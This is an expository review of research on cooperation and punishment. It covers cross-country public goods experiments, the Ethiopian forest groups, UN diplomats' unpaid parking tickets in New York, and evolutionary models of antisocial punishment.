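The meta-analysis may also have missed real differences in cooperation. In *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025) ran the same experiment with nationally representative samples in 125 countries, totaling 50,339 people. Each person was paired with a stranger from the same country and chose either $100 or $70, adjusted for local purchasing power. If both chose $70, a charity that fights global warming would receive $400. Worldwide, 69 percent chose $70, but the share ranged from 28 percent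 in Egypt to 92 percent in the most cooperative countries.

Andre and colleagues point out that 85 percent of the studies in the earlier meta-analysis used student samples and about 80 percent used Western samples. The experiments also varied widely in design, so Spadaro and colleagues had to adjust for these differences statistically before comparing countries. Their country scores are uncorrelated with those of Andre and colleagues.

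The newer experiment also has weaknesses. The cooperative choice paid for climate protection, so it partly measures how much people care about the climate. Participants were also unlikely to be paid, since the researchers would pay only a tenth of them in just one of the 114 countries. But cooperation in the experiment was associated with higher rates of blood donation and vaccination, so the experiment probably measures something real. It also used the same protocol everywhere, which makes it the better guide to whether countries differ in cooperation. It didn't include punishment, so it can't settle whether countries differ in their response to punishment.

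### Attitudes, beliefs and punishment in four countries

People may contribute little because they don't want to cooperate, because they expect others not to, or because they see no threat of punishment. In *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies*, Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023) measured all three among 360 students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey. They chose Morocco and Turkey because both are culturally distant from the other two.

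The students first played one round without punishment, under the same payoff rules as in the sixteen cities. They chose a contribution and also filled in a table stating what they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three players, from 0 to 20 tokens. The table measured their willingness to cooperate conditionally. They also guessed the others' average contribution and earned more if they guessed accurately. The researchers could then look up each student's guess in that student's table to predict the contribution, and see whether a low one came from unwillingness to cooperate or from low expectations of the others.

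Conditional cooperators were the largest group in every country, and their share did not differ significantly. Students in the United States and Britain were more optimistic and somewhat more responsive, offering about 0.44 tokens more for each extra token from the others, compared with 0.29 in Morocco and Turkey. In a simulation by Weber and colleagues, beliefs accounted for 37 percent of the difference in contributions between the two pairs of countries and attitudes for 14 percent, leaving about half unexplained.

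Beliefs are therefore the best of the three explanations, though they fit Morocco better than Turkey. Turkish students were about as optimistic as British and American students in the game without punishment, but they contributed less.

The students then played one round with punishment in new groups, without knowing the results of the first game. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 2. The table shows average contributions in tokens.

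| Country | Students | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 106 | 7.10 | 8.06 | +0.96 |
| United Kingdom | 88 | 7.88 | 10.39 | +2.51 |
| Morocco | 80 | 4.63 | 5.36 | +0.73 |
| Turkey | 86 | 5.65 | 5.47 | −0.18 |

The increases in the United States and Britain were statistically significant, while the changes in Morocco and Turkey were not. But the Moroccan increase was not much smaller than the American one, so these results are weak evidence that punishment works differently in Morocco than in the United States.

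Actual punishment can't explain why contributions differed. Students punished free riders to a similar degree in both pairs of countries, and antisocial punishment was slightly more common in the United States and Britain. But American and British students expected more punishment for free riding than the others did, and more than they actually gave one another. Moroccan students expected the least.

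This conflicts with the sixteen-city results, in which students in Istanbul did a lot of antisocial punishment. The most likely reason is that the four-country game lasted only one round, so nobody could take revenge. However, Weber and colleagues note that earlier one-round experiments found antisocial punishment in Russia and almost none in Switzerland, so revenge is probably not the only cause of antisocial punishment.

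If people contribute little mainly because they expect others to contribute little, enforcement might raise contributions without first changing what people value. It would have to convince people that free riders will be punished and that others will therefore contribute. Simply allowing strangers to punish one another did not convince the students in Morocco. Weber and colleagues suggest that expectations like theirs come from everyday experience of how people behave, so a short experiment may do little to change them.

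### Beyond students and beyond fines

Almost all the evidence on punishment in different countries comes from students. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, tested representative samples of the British and American public, 2,010 people in all. Across six games with strangers, the most common strategy was never to punish anyone. Of those who never punished, 72 percent said they would have reduced someone's earnings if it had been free. In the sixteen cities, fewer than one student in five never punished, but those students had ten rounds to punish and could hope to influence people they would meet again.

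The general public may therefore be less willing to pay for punishment than the student experiments suggest, even in countries where peer punishment works well among students. But Claessens and colleagues studied only two countries, both rich and Western, so they could not test whether the effect of punishment varies as much between general populations as it does between student samples.

These experiments are also limited because fines are only one way to enforce cooperation. In *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, Otto (2026) asks why societies come to rely on different methods. The Pashtun code of honor requires violent revenge for dishonesty. Chinese clans historically shut cheats out of future dealings, and Quechua farming communities relied on mutual obligation.

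Otto built a mathematical model in which people can enforce cooperation by ending a relationship, damaging a cheat's reputation or taking revenge. These methods work only if people remain willing to carry them out even though doing so leaves them worse off, and the model relates that willingness to cultural beliefs. It predicts that people rely more on reputation where they put less weight on the future, feel moral duties mainly towards their own group and depend heavily on reciprocity between two people. Revenge should be more common where people believe that an insult takes away their honor until they respond, and where they put more weight on the future. Otto found strong support for these predictions in data on 128 preindustrial societies and 272 present-day regions in 46 countries.

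In the standard punishment game, players are anonymous and can't warn others about cheats or refuse to deal with them. People from a society that relies on reputation might do badly in the game but still enforce cooperation well in everyday life. So the failure of peer punishment in a laboratory in Athens or Riyadh doesn't show that people there lack norms they can enforce.

### Can trust, norms, law and wealth be told apart?

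Existing comparisons cannot separate these traits. The effect of punishment has a rank correlation of 0.50 with trust, 0.53 with national wealth and 0.60 with norms of civic cooperation, calculated from Balliet and Van Lange's figures. With only 17 or 18 countries, these differences are too small to show which trait is most closely related to the effect of punishment.

When Balliet and Van Lange included trust, civic norms, wealth, democracy and features of the experimental design in one statistical model, the estimated effects of trust and civic norms were almost equal, at 0.23 and 0.24. Trust was statistically significant and civic norms narrowly missed significance, but that is a poor reason to prefer trust. Wealth appeared to matter until they added democracy to the model. The model treats 69 experimental results as separate observations, although they provide only 18 different values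 for trust.

Balliet and Van Lange did not include the rule of law in their analysis. It could explain some of the apparent effect of trust, since Weber and colleagues report a correlation of 0.46 between trust and the rule of law across 57 countries.

Countries with unusual combinations of traits are the most useful for separating the traits' effects. Turkey had the highest civic-norms score in the meta-analysis but the lowest trust, and punishment had a fairly small effect there, which favors trust as the explanation. Saudi Arabia had high trust but no benefit from punishment, which counts against it. China was poor and undemocratic but had high trust, and punishment worked well there. The evidence for each country comes from only one group of students, in Istanbul, Riyadh and Chengdu respectively.

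Across 125 countries, Andre and colleagues found that cooperation was related to wealth, trust, civic values and the quality of institutions, and was lower where family ties had historically been tight. Having more countries helps to separate these influences, but even with 125 they did not try to establish which mattered most, because the traits have probably developed together over a long period. Otto similarly argues that cultural traits come in bundles that support one another. If so, there may be no clear answer to how much trust or law matters on its own at the level of whole countries.

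*Macro-Level Institutions and Micro-Level Economic Behavior* (2024) follows the same countries as their institutions change, so lasting features such as geography or religious history can't explain the result. It matches 1,126 laboratory experiments from 51 countries to measures of national institutions between 1996 and 2017. People behaved more prosocially when their government was more effective and regulated less. Other things may have changed at the same time, including who took part in experiments, and the analysis covers prosocial behavior in general, not the effect of punishment. Still, the result gives some support to the idea that institutions can change how people treat strangers.

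## Forest groups in Ethiopia and parked diplomats in New York

In most of the experiments so far, strangers played for tokens and never met again, but in two field settings people had to live with the results of enforcement. In the Bale Mountains of Ethiopia, groups of herders had to keep their own members from overgrazing a shared forest, and written rules clearly helped only in groups with many conditional cooperators. In New York, the city got almost all United Nations diplomats to stop parking illegally, whatever the norms in their home countries.

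### Guarding a shared forest

The Arsi Oromo people of the Bale Mountains graze cattle in the forest, and the cattle eat young trees. The economist Devesh Rustagi explains in *The Interdependence of Rules and Civic Values in Commons Management* (2020) that by 2000, so few young trees remained that the forest would have died within a few decades. In 2000, the regional government and the German development agency GIZ launched a programme that gave each of 56 existing groups secure property rights over its own block of forest. Members may graze animals and harvest timber, but must maintain the tree cover and keep outsiders away.

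A herder who lets cattle into the forest gets all the benefit of the grazing, while the whole group bears the loss of young trees. Every few years, the authorities count each group's young trees and charge a higher rent to groups with fewer. But the whole group owes the rent, so a member who overgrazes pays only part of the increase. At the first count, in 2005, the groups averaged 67 young trees per hectare, though some had only 13 and others more than 165.

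Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, asked whether differences in conditional cooperation could explain differences like these. They used an anonymous public goods game, which pairs of group members played once, because they could not have identified conditional cooperators by watching people in the forest. A selfish herder may hold back to protect a reputation, and a willing cooperator may graze freely because everyone else does. Each player received six one-birr notes, about a day's wage. Each birr contributed returned 0.75 birr to each of the two players, so a pair who contributed everything earned 9 birr each, against 6 if both kept their money.

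As in the four-country study, players stated how much they would give in response to each amount their partner might contribute. The rank correlation between the partner's contribution and the player's measures how strongly the player reciprocates. It is 0 for a free rider and close to 1 for a consistent conditional cooperator. Across the 709 players and 51 groups in Rustagi's data, group averages ranged from 0 to 0.92, with a mean of about 0.5. The groups share an ethnicity, a religion and a government, and a country-level score for civic norms, like the one in the sixteen-city study, would be the same for all of them.

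Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld compared 49 of the groups and found that those with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests. They also found that conditional cooperators protected the forest by patrolling it. Members spend an average of 28 hours a month on patrol, according to figures Rustagi published later. Because patrolling takes so much time and the whole group benefits from it, each member has a reason to leave it to others. Peer punishment has the same second-order free-rider problem.

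### Rules without cooperators, cooperators without rules

In 46 percent of the groups, written rules banned grazing for two to five months each year, during the rainy season, when tree seeds germinate. Members enforced the rules themselves. They gave a warning for the first offence and a fine per animal for the second and third, and they could expel someone from the group for a fourth.

Rustagi divided the 51 groups by whether they had such rules and whether most of their members were conditional cooperators. The table shows the average number of young trees per hectare in 2005, calculated from the differences he reports.

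| | No grazing rules | Grazing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators in the minority | 48 | 63 |
| Conditional cooperators in the majority | 48 | 98 |

This is some of the best field evidence for the amplifier view, because rules were associated with many more trees in groups where most members were conditional cooperators. In groups where conditional cooperators were in the minority, the difference of 15 trees was not statistically significant. But judging from the overall average, only about six of those groups had rules, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit.

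A later version of the paper, *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital in Commons Management*, controls for geography, clan, village and other characteristics. With these controls, groups with rules but little conditional cooperation mostly had fewer young trees than groups with neither, and in some analyses the difference was significant. Rustagi suggests, without direct evidence, that people may become frustrated with rules that nobody enforces, or that free riders may punish those who try to enforce them. Since the simple comparison showed the opposite, it remains unclear whether rules help, hurt or do nothing where cooperators are few.

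The left-hand column of the table suggests that good norms are not enough on their own. Among groups without rules, those full of conditional cooperators had no more young trees than those full of free riders. Their willingness to cooperate had a visible effect only when they had rules to enforce, much as the students in Melbourne contributed little until punishment became possible. Rustagi concludes that earlier studies, including his own, may have credited conditional cooperators with a benefit that came from combining them with rules.

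He also looked at how the combination might work. Conditional cooperators in groups with rules spent twice as much time patrolling as those in groups without rules, and they were almost certain that violators would be punished. They also expected their partner to contribute more in the public goods game, even though the game was anonymous and had no punishment. Living under enforced rules may have taught them to expect more from others. Groups whose members already trusted one another may also have found it easier to adopt rules.

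### Leaders who punish fairly and leaders who don't

In *Leader Punishment and Cooperation in Groups*, Kosfeld and Rustagi (2015) tested how the forest groups' leaders used the power to punish. The leaders watched group members in a social dilemma experiment and could punish them as third parties. They all faced the same situation but punished in very different ways. Some punished in ways that promoted a more equal division of earnings and a larger total. Others, whom Kosfeld and Rustagi call antisocial, punished indiscriminately. The term is slightly broader here than in the sixteen-city study, because these leaders were not contributors comparing themselves with others.

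Forests did well under leaders who emphasised equality and efficiency, and relatively badly under antisocial leaders. This complicates the idea that societies can avoid antisocial punishment by leaving punishment to an authority. Giving one person the power to punish removes ordinary members' opportunities for revenge, but it does not ensure that the person punishes the right people. If a leader punishes everyone alike, a herder gains nothing by keeping cattle out of the forest.

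Leadership does not seem to explain the benefit of combining rules with conditional cooperators. Rustagi found that the benefit remained when he took the type of leader into account.

### Cause and effect in the forest

Causation could run the other way. A group with a thriving forest may find cooperation easy, and one with many young trees has more reason to protect them with rules. Rustagi argues that the groups' norms and rules existed before the tree counts. But he ran the public goods game in 2008, three years after the first count, so he has to assume that people's willingness to cooperate stayed fairly stable in between.

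Two other checks make reverse causation less likely. The number of mature trees, which reflects the state of the forest before the programme, was unrelated to conditional cooperation, grazing rules or their combination. When the authorities counted the trees again in 2012 and 2013, after the game, the combination had a similar effect in the 27 groups with data.

Better soil or greater wealth, for example, might still have produced both better cooperation and better forests. One of Rustagi's tests uses the diet of cattle, which eat young broadleaf trees but avoid conifers and cannot destroy mature trees. In the 38 groups with data on individual species, the combination of rules and conditional cooperators was associated with more young broadleaf trees, but not with more young conifers or mature trees of either kind. Good soil or rain would probably have helped the conifers too. The increase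 was especially large for *Hagenia abyssinica*, a broadleaf tree that cattle particularly like.

He also compared neighbouring groups whose forests border each other, and again the groups with both rules and conditional cooperators did better than those with only one or neither. Together these tests are strong evidence that restraint in grazing saved the trees. They are weaker evidence about why some groups managed to restrain grazing, because nobody assigned rules or cooperators to groups at random.

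The evidence on leaders is more open to the same doubt. The leaders all faced identical situations in the experiment, so the players' behaviour on the day cannot explain why some leaders punished differently from others. But a leader may have started punishing indiscriminately after years of dealing with members who ignored every rule, and groups that cooperate well may be better at choosing leaders.

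### Where the cooperators came from

In *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules* (2023), Rustagi traces some of the differences between groups to the 1890s, when Emperor Menelik II defeated the Arsi and built garrisons in places that were easy to defend. The garrisons later became markets, so a group's distance from a market depends largely on these military decisions. For every additional 1.1 hours' walk from a market, groups scored 0.16 lower on the measure of conditional cooperation, their members patrolled for 6 fewer hours a month, and they were 22 percentage points less likely to have grazing rules.

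Rustagi attributes this to the livestock trade. Buyers cannot easily tell whether an animal is healthy, and there is no impartial court to settle disputes. People who live far from a market can trade within their own social network, where reputation keeps them honest, but those who live nearby often deal with strangers. They punish cheats by refusing to trade with them again, and may hold a cheat's whole clan responsible. Rustagi argues that because this system rewarded honesty, people came to internalise it. Distance from markets for goods whose quality buyers can check, such as utensils and synthetic textiles, had no effect on cooperation or rules.

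If he is right, the norms that made grazing rules effective grew partly out of an earlier system of enforcement, as the creator view predicts. But this took generations. The profits from honest trade may also have mattered as much as the threat of exclusion, and his study does not separate their effects.

### Parking without penalties

*Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) studies the parking habits of United Nations diplomats from 149 countries. New York police could ticket diplomats' cars, but diplomatic immunity meant that nobody could make the diplomats pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. The most common offence was stopping in a no-standing or loading zone, which usually meant blocking a driveway or business entrance.

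A driver who cared only about convenience would have parked illegally whenever it helped. Some diplomats did so almost every working day, while others had no unpaid tickets. The table shows unpaid tickets per diplomat per year at eight countries' missions, before and after the city gained the power to act on them in late 2002. A higher corruption score means experts and investors considered the country more corrupt.

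| Country | Corruption score, 1998 | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 0.50 | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Benin | 0.76 | 50.4 | 6.50 |
| Italy | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Colombia | 0.61 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Norway | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Diplomats from more corrupt countries generally left more tickets unpaid. In Fisman and Miguel's statistical model, a drop in corruption from Nigeria's level to Norway's corresponds to about 80 percent fewer violations. Differences in national income did not explain the pattern, which also held for tickets issued late at night and more than five blocks from the United Nations, when diplomats were probably not working. But a country's corruption only roughly predicted its own mission's record. Kuwait had the worst record despite a fairly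 good corruption score, and the simple correlation between corruption and tickets per diplomat was only 0.18.

Fisman and Miguel found little sign that diplomats held back from illegal parking because they feared punishment by their own governments. Such fear would have meant that their restraint reflected enforcement at home more than personal values. Diplomats who collected many tickets early in their stay did not leave New York sooner than others, and a search of 504 European news outlets found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking violations, most about the general problem. A former city official also recalled that missions rarely punished their staff for parking tickets.

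Good norms seem to have weakened without enforcement. Diplomats committed more parking violations the longer they stayed in New York, perhaps because they learned that nothing would happen to them. The proportional increase was fastest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, though from a very low starting point, and it occurred almost entirely before the city could enforce its rules. This difference between countries is less certain than the general increase, because it lost statistical significance when each diplomat was compared only with their own earlier behaviour.

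### When the city could act

In October 2002 the State Department allowed New York to revoke the diplomatic plates of vehicles with three or more unpaid tickets. The city stripped plates from the vehicles of 30 countries as a warning to others. A separate law allowed the federal government to deduct unpaid fines, plus a 10 percent surcharge, from a country's foreign aid, but the government never did.

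Unpaid violations fell by over 98 percent, from about 200 a year for the average mission to about 4. The diplomats had mostly stopped parking illegally, rather than continuing to do so and paying their tickets. When Fisman and Miguel included paid tickets, the yearly number of violations still fell by about 94 percent, calculated from their estimate.

Enforcement reduced violations by about the same proportion among diplomats whose home countries had weak norms as among other diplomats. On the strong amplifier view, it should have achieved little among the first group. Fisman and Miguel's estimate of how much the effect of enforcement varied with corruption is close to zero, although its margin of error is wide. Even at the unfavourable end of that margin, diplomats from the most corrupt countries would have cut their unpaid violations by more than 90 percent. Because these diplomats had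 committed more violations to begin with, enforcement prevented more illegal parking among them than among diplomats with better norms.

The study has no comparison group of diplomats exempt from enforcement, and violations had already fallen once, after the attacks of September 2001. Still, such a large drop just as enforcement began makes other explanations unlikely. Norms also continued to matter, since corruption in diplomats' home countries predicted the few remaining violations about as well as it had predicted the earlier ones.

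This supports part of the creator view, that enforcement can produce good behaviour where it was lacking. It does not show that enforcement produced good norms, because the city kept its new power throughout the period covered by the data, which ends in November 2005. We therefore don't know how the diplomats would have parked if the threat had been removed. Laboratory experiments can test what happens after a threat is removed.

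### Enforcers from inside and outside the group

In New York, city employees issued the parking tickets as part of their jobs, so the city did not depend on the diplomats to police one another. Nobody had to give up free time or quarrel with a neighbour to enforce the rules, as members of a forest patrol might. The diplomats therefore faced no second-order free-rider problem.

The offence was also easy to prove. A ticket recorded the car's plate number and the time and place of the violation, whereas a forest group has to find cattle on steep, wooded land and work out whose they are. And diplomats could not fine the police or punish colleagues who parked legally, whereas free riders in the sixteen cities could punish cooperators. Diplomats could therefore expect to lose their plates only if they kept breaking the rules.

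These features occurred together, so the parking case cannot show which of them mattered most. Compliance was also unusually easy, because diplomats only had to avoid a specific act and each mission had two legal parking spaces at the United Nations. The threat of losing a licence plate may not be enough to get people to contribute time or money to a common project.

A defender of the amplifier view could still argue that enforcers need good norms, but would have to give up the claim that the people subject to enforcement need them too. On this argument, enforcement worked in New York because the city had a functioning administration, which itself rests on good norms. Fisman and Miguel acknowledge that changes in the law are not always enforced in many poorer countries, and a city whose officers took bribes would probably have had less success. In the Ethiopian forests, the enforcers were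 also the people subject to enforcement, which may be why grazing rules achieved so much less in groups with few conditional cooperators.

The Ethiopian groups also faced outside pressure, since their rent rose as the number of young trees fell. Groups still differed enormously, probably because the higher rent penalised the whole group rather than the herder who broke the rules. Outside enforcement may have more effect when it reaches the people who use the forest. In Cameroon, *The interactive effect of endogenous and exogenous institutions on forest use practices* examined 446 households subject to both state-based and community-based forest institutions. State-based institutions significantly limited how much people took from the forest, and so did the interaction between the two kinds.

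## When anyone may punish anyone

Diplomats in New York could not fine the police, and students in the sixteen cities did not know who had punished them. Other researchers have removed such limits. Some let punished players identify their punishers and retaliate, and others built evolutionary models in which every kind of player can punish every other kind.

### Striking back

In 2008, the economist Nikos Nikiforakis published a version of the public goods game with a second punishment stage. Players contributed and punished as usual, then learned who had punished them and could pay to reduce those people's earnings in return, which economists call counter-punishment. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2026) reports that cooperators became less willing to punish free riders and cooperation broke down. Groups with counter-punishment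 also earned less than groups with no punishment.

If the target of a punishment point in the sixteen-city game retaliates with one of their own, the punisher loses 4 tokens instead of 1. To break even, the punisher then needs the target to contribute 10 extra tokens later instead of 2.5. The exchange destroys 8 tokens, and the group needs more than 13 extra tokens in contributions to recover them. Even rare retaliation can do damage, because a cooperator who expects it may decide not to punish.

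Rand and Nowak (2011) write in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games* that people in Western countries seldom punish cooperators except in retaliation. Good norms may therefore prevent unprovoked punishment of cooperators without preventing feuds. If so, even a society like Boston's could lose the benefit of punishment once free riders know who punished them.

Elsewhere, cooperators risked punishment from the start. Rand and Nowak reanalysed the first punishment round in Muscat, Minsk, Samara, Riyadh and Dnipropetrovsk and found no significant difference in how often students punished people who had given less than the punisher and people who had given as much or more.

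### A model with no limits on punishment

Most evolutionary models had assumed that only cooperators punish and that they punish only free riders. In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) found that such punishers could establish themselves if people were free to stay out of the common project, but that free riders tended to win if everyone had to take part.

Rand and Nowak kept this set-up but let everyone punish. Their main example has 100 players in random groups of five. Cooperators pay 1 unit into a project. Free riders, whom modellers call defectors, join the project without paying. Loners stay out and receive a fixed income of 1. The contributions triple in value and everyone who joined shares them equally, so in a group of five cooperators each earns 2, and in a group of five free riders each earns nothing. If only one member of a group wants to join, there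 is no project and all five receive the loner's income.

Each player can then pay 0.3 to take 1 unit from any other member of the group. A player's total payoff is:

earnings from the project, or the loner's income − 1 × number of punishments received − 0.3 × number of punishments given

A strategy specifies whether the player cooperates, free rides or opts out, and whether they punish cooperators, free riders and loners. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. The earlier model had only four: cooperators, free riders and loners who never punish, and cooperators who punish free riders.

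Strategies spread through imitation. At each step, one randomly chosen player may change strategy. Occasionally this player picks a strategy at random (a mutation). Otherwise the player copies someone, with probability proportional to e raised to the power of that person's payoff, so someone who earns 1 unit more than another player is about 2.7 times as likely to be copied. Rand and Nowak say the process can represent either genetic evolution or social learning.

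When mutations are very rare, a new strategy either takes over the whole population or dies out before another appears. A strategy's long-run success then depends on how easily it invades the others and how well it resists invasion.

### One invasion, worked through

Suppose that 99 players cooperate and never punish, and one free rider appears. The free rider is always grouped with four cooperators. Their 4 units become 12, and the free rider receives a fifth of that, 2.4. The cooperators average 1.98, slightly less than 2, because a few of them share a group with the free rider. A player who reconsiders is about 1.5 times as likely to copy the free rider as to copy any particular cooperator, so free riding tends to spread.

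If the 99 cooperators all punish free riders, the newcomer receives four punishments and ends with 2.4 − 4 = −1.6. The cooperators still average 1.96. Players are now about 35 times as likely to copy any particular cooperator as the free rider, and the invasion almost certainly fails.

The same calculation works for the other two kinds of population. The table, calculated from the payoff rules above, lists the newcomer's payoff, then the average payoff of the 99 residents.

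| 99 residents | One newcomer | Residents never punish | Residents punish the newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | Free rider | 2.40 against 1.98 | −1.60 against 1.96 |
| Free riders | Loner | 1.00 against 0.00 | −3.00 against −0.01 |
| Loners | Cooperator | 1.00 against 1.00 | −3.00 against 0.99 |

Without punishment, the population cycles as free riders replace cooperators, loners replace free riders, and cooperators replace loners. A single cooperator among loners has no advantage, but if chance produces a second, the two earn 2 each whenever they meet.

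In the four-strategy model, only cooperators can use punishment to defend themselves, so the cycle stops when it reaches cooperators who punish free riders. With all 24 strategies, free riders can also use punishment to keep out loners, and loners can use it to keep out cooperators. This gives an evolutionary explanation for antisocial punishment, since it protects a population of loners from cooperators who would otherwise replace them.

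None of these defences lasts forever. When there is nobody to punish, punishers earn as much as players of the same kind who never punish, so punishment can disappear by chance, and then the cycle resumes.

Rand and Nowak repeated the calculation for 100,000 random combinations of returns, costs and fines. The table shows the average long-run share of each kind of player.

| | No punishment | Cooperators can punish free riders | Anyone can punish anyone |
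|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 33.7% | 86.8% | 33.6% |
| Free riders | 18.4% | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| Loners | 47.9% | 7.6% | 36.8% |

With the full set of strategies, punishment no longer increased cooperation, and cooperators made up less than half the population in over 98 percent of the combinations. About 40 percent of players had strategies that punished cooperators, and roughly four-fifths of those players were loners. About 41 percent had strategies that punished free riders. Everyone would have been better off without punishment, but in a population that had given it up, players who began punishing potential invaders would have done better than the rest. Rand and Nowak therefore see punishment as self-interested, and refraining from it as a form of cooperation.

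### Does the model describe people?

Students in the sixteen cities could not opt out of the game. When Rand and Nowak removed loners, who opt out, from their model, cooperation almost disappeared, and the population divided equally between free riders who punished cooperators and free riders who punished nobody. Rand and Nowak acknowledge that students in Boston behaved nothing like this. They suggest that people bring habits into the laboratory from everyday life, where they can often walk away from a joint project.

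Rand and Nowak tested this idea with two online experiments. In one, 73 people could play a game or take a fixed payment instead, and then all had to play a second game. The 32 percent who declined the first game contributed about 20 of their 40 cents in the second, while the others contributed about 30. In the other experiment, with 196 people, those who declined the first game later punished full contributors more than the others did, but punished people who gave nothing about as much. This held even after Rand and Nowak accounted for how much the punishers had contributed.

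Later field experiments with more varied participants did not confirm this. Low contributors did most of the antisocial punishment, while loners, who opted out, mostly avoided everyone. Punishment also worked better when participation was compulsory, whereas in the model cooperation survives only if people can opt out. Rand and Nowak have shown how antisocial punishment could evolve, but loners probably account for little of it in practice.

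Differences in the return from common projects may also help explain why societies differ. In the model, high levels of cooperation required a large return and very weak punishment. In combinations where cooperators made up more than 65 percent of the population, a punishment took away 0.11 units on average, compared with 7.45 across all combinations. Rand and Nowak connect the return to the rule of law, since corruption makes public projects more expensive. But players in all sixteen cities were offered the same return, so this can explain the differences between cities only if players were following habits learned from the payoffs at home.

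Weak punishment seems an odd way to raise contributions, because experiments have found that people contribute more when punishment does more damage. Rand and Nowak reply that in two such experiments the difference appeared only after several rounds. They intend their model to explain the intuitions people start with, not what they learn during a game.

### Who is exempt, and who bothers to punish

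The effect of allowing every kind of punishment depends heavily on loners, who don't take part in the group effort. In *Leaving the loners alone* (2012), García and Traulsen proposed a rule under which loners can neither punish nor be punished. Punishment then can't stop loners from replacing free riders or cooperators from replacing loners, but cooperators can still punish free riders. Antisocial punishment also remains possible among those who take part. When mutations are rare, punishment under this rule supports cooperation again.

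Hauser, Nowak and Rand describe this result in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics* and show that it fails when mutations are common. If players often choose strategies at random, every strategy remains present, however badly it does. As many players therefore punish cooperators as punish free riders, and the two effects cancel out. Under García and Traulsen's rule, frequent mutation even makes punishment reduce cooperation, because loners escape the fines that cooperators and free riders both pay. Which result applies to people depends on how much they experiment. Hauser and colleagues note that people generally avoid strategies that are always worse than another, but that some research on cooperation games has found a good deal of random play.

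In these models, any player can meet any other. In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017), players instead interact only with their neighbours, so cooperators can survive by clustering together. If the return from the project is high enough for them to do this without punishment, antisocial punishment does no harm. At lower returns, antisocial punishers face their own second-order free-rider problem, because some free riders leave the punishing of cooperators to others. These free riders weaken the antisocial punishers, which helps the cooperators who punish free riders.

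But local interaction is not always enough. Hauser and colleagues cite an earlier model of players on a grid in which antisocial punishment stopped cooperators from invading a population of free riders. Coordination among punishers doesn't reliably help either. McCabe found in *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* that an earlier success of coordinated punishment depended on free riders being unable to punish back.

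Reputation offers a more direct remedy. In *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game* (2021), players can adjust their behaviour to one another's reputations, and a social norm determines how much opting out or free riding damages a reputation. Reputation and punishment together produced high cooperation and almost eliminated antisocial punishment, provided the norm did not judge opting out more harshly than free riding. Of these models, this one comes closest to the amplifier view, because the same power to punish has different effects depending on what the society disapproves of. But the norm is built into the model, so the result does not show where such norms come from.

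A rule about when to punish might also limit antisocial punishment. In *Probabilistic punishment proportional to the payoff difference* (2026), the chance of punishment depends on how much players' earnings differ. Under this rule, antisocial punishment has no evolutionary advantage and cooperators always come out ahead. This is probably because free riders earn more than cooperators in the same group, so punishment based on earnings falls mainly on them.

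*The social benefits of "anti-social" punishment* found that conditional cooperators can sustain cooperation by punishing people who cooperate unconditionally. Unconditional cooperators make free riding more profitable because they give to everyone, including free riders.

### When an institution penalises the enforcers

Authorities often discourage private punishment, which they may regard as vigilantism. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when an institution penalises people who punish free riders. Players meet in pairs and either cooperate or free ride. Some cooperators give up some of their earnings to punish free riders, and others do so to reward fellow cooperators. The institution can raise or lower the earnings of any of these groups.

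Without the institution, a punisher earns what an ordinary cooperator earns, minus the cost of punishing multiplied by the share of free riders in the population. When free riders are rare, punishers lose almost nothing and can survive. A fine on punishers removes this protection, since they now earn less than ordinary cooperators even when there is nobody to punish. As they disappear, free riding becomes profitable again. If nobody gives rewards, a free rider earns more than an ordinary cooperator by:

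1 − damage done by a punishment × share of punishers

If each punishment takes away 3 units, for example, free riding pays whenever punishers make up less than a third of the population.

Nguyen and colleagues found that penalising punishers and rewarders reduced cooperation and left the population poorer. Fining free riders directly was the only institutional punishment that worked consistently. Rewarding the punishers and rewarders improved cooperation and total earnings, while subsidising ordinary cooperators did little. Without help from the institution, peer punishment produced the most cooperation, but peer rewards did more for total earnings.

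The peer punishers in this model never punish cooperators, so the model can't show whether an authority should suppress private punishment in places like Muscat, where much of that punishment is aimed at cooperators. The model does suggest that an authority that stops citizens from punishing free riders has to punish the free riders itself.

The public can undermine enforcers too. Topaz models "defenders" of democratic norms, "disruptors" who break them, and a public that excuses the disruptors but penalises anyone who confronts them. Defenders would beat disruptors if the public were absent. With the public present, disruptors can keep returning, or they can coexist stably with the public, without any defenders. Topaz assumes that the people who excuse norm-breaking also penalise confrontation, and notes that nobody has tested this directly.

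### When the starting population matters

With peer punishment, the outcome depends on where a population starts, because free riders are fined more when more people are willing to punish them. In Rand and Nowak's example without loners, suppose all 100 players are either free riders or cooperators who punish them. By their payoff formulas, the punishers do better than the free riders only when there are at least 32 punishers. With 20 punishers, free riders earn 0.59 more than punishers and tend to take over. With 50, punishers earn 0.99 more and free riding tends to disappear. Two societies with identical rules can therefore end up at opposite extremes, as the amplifier view would predict.

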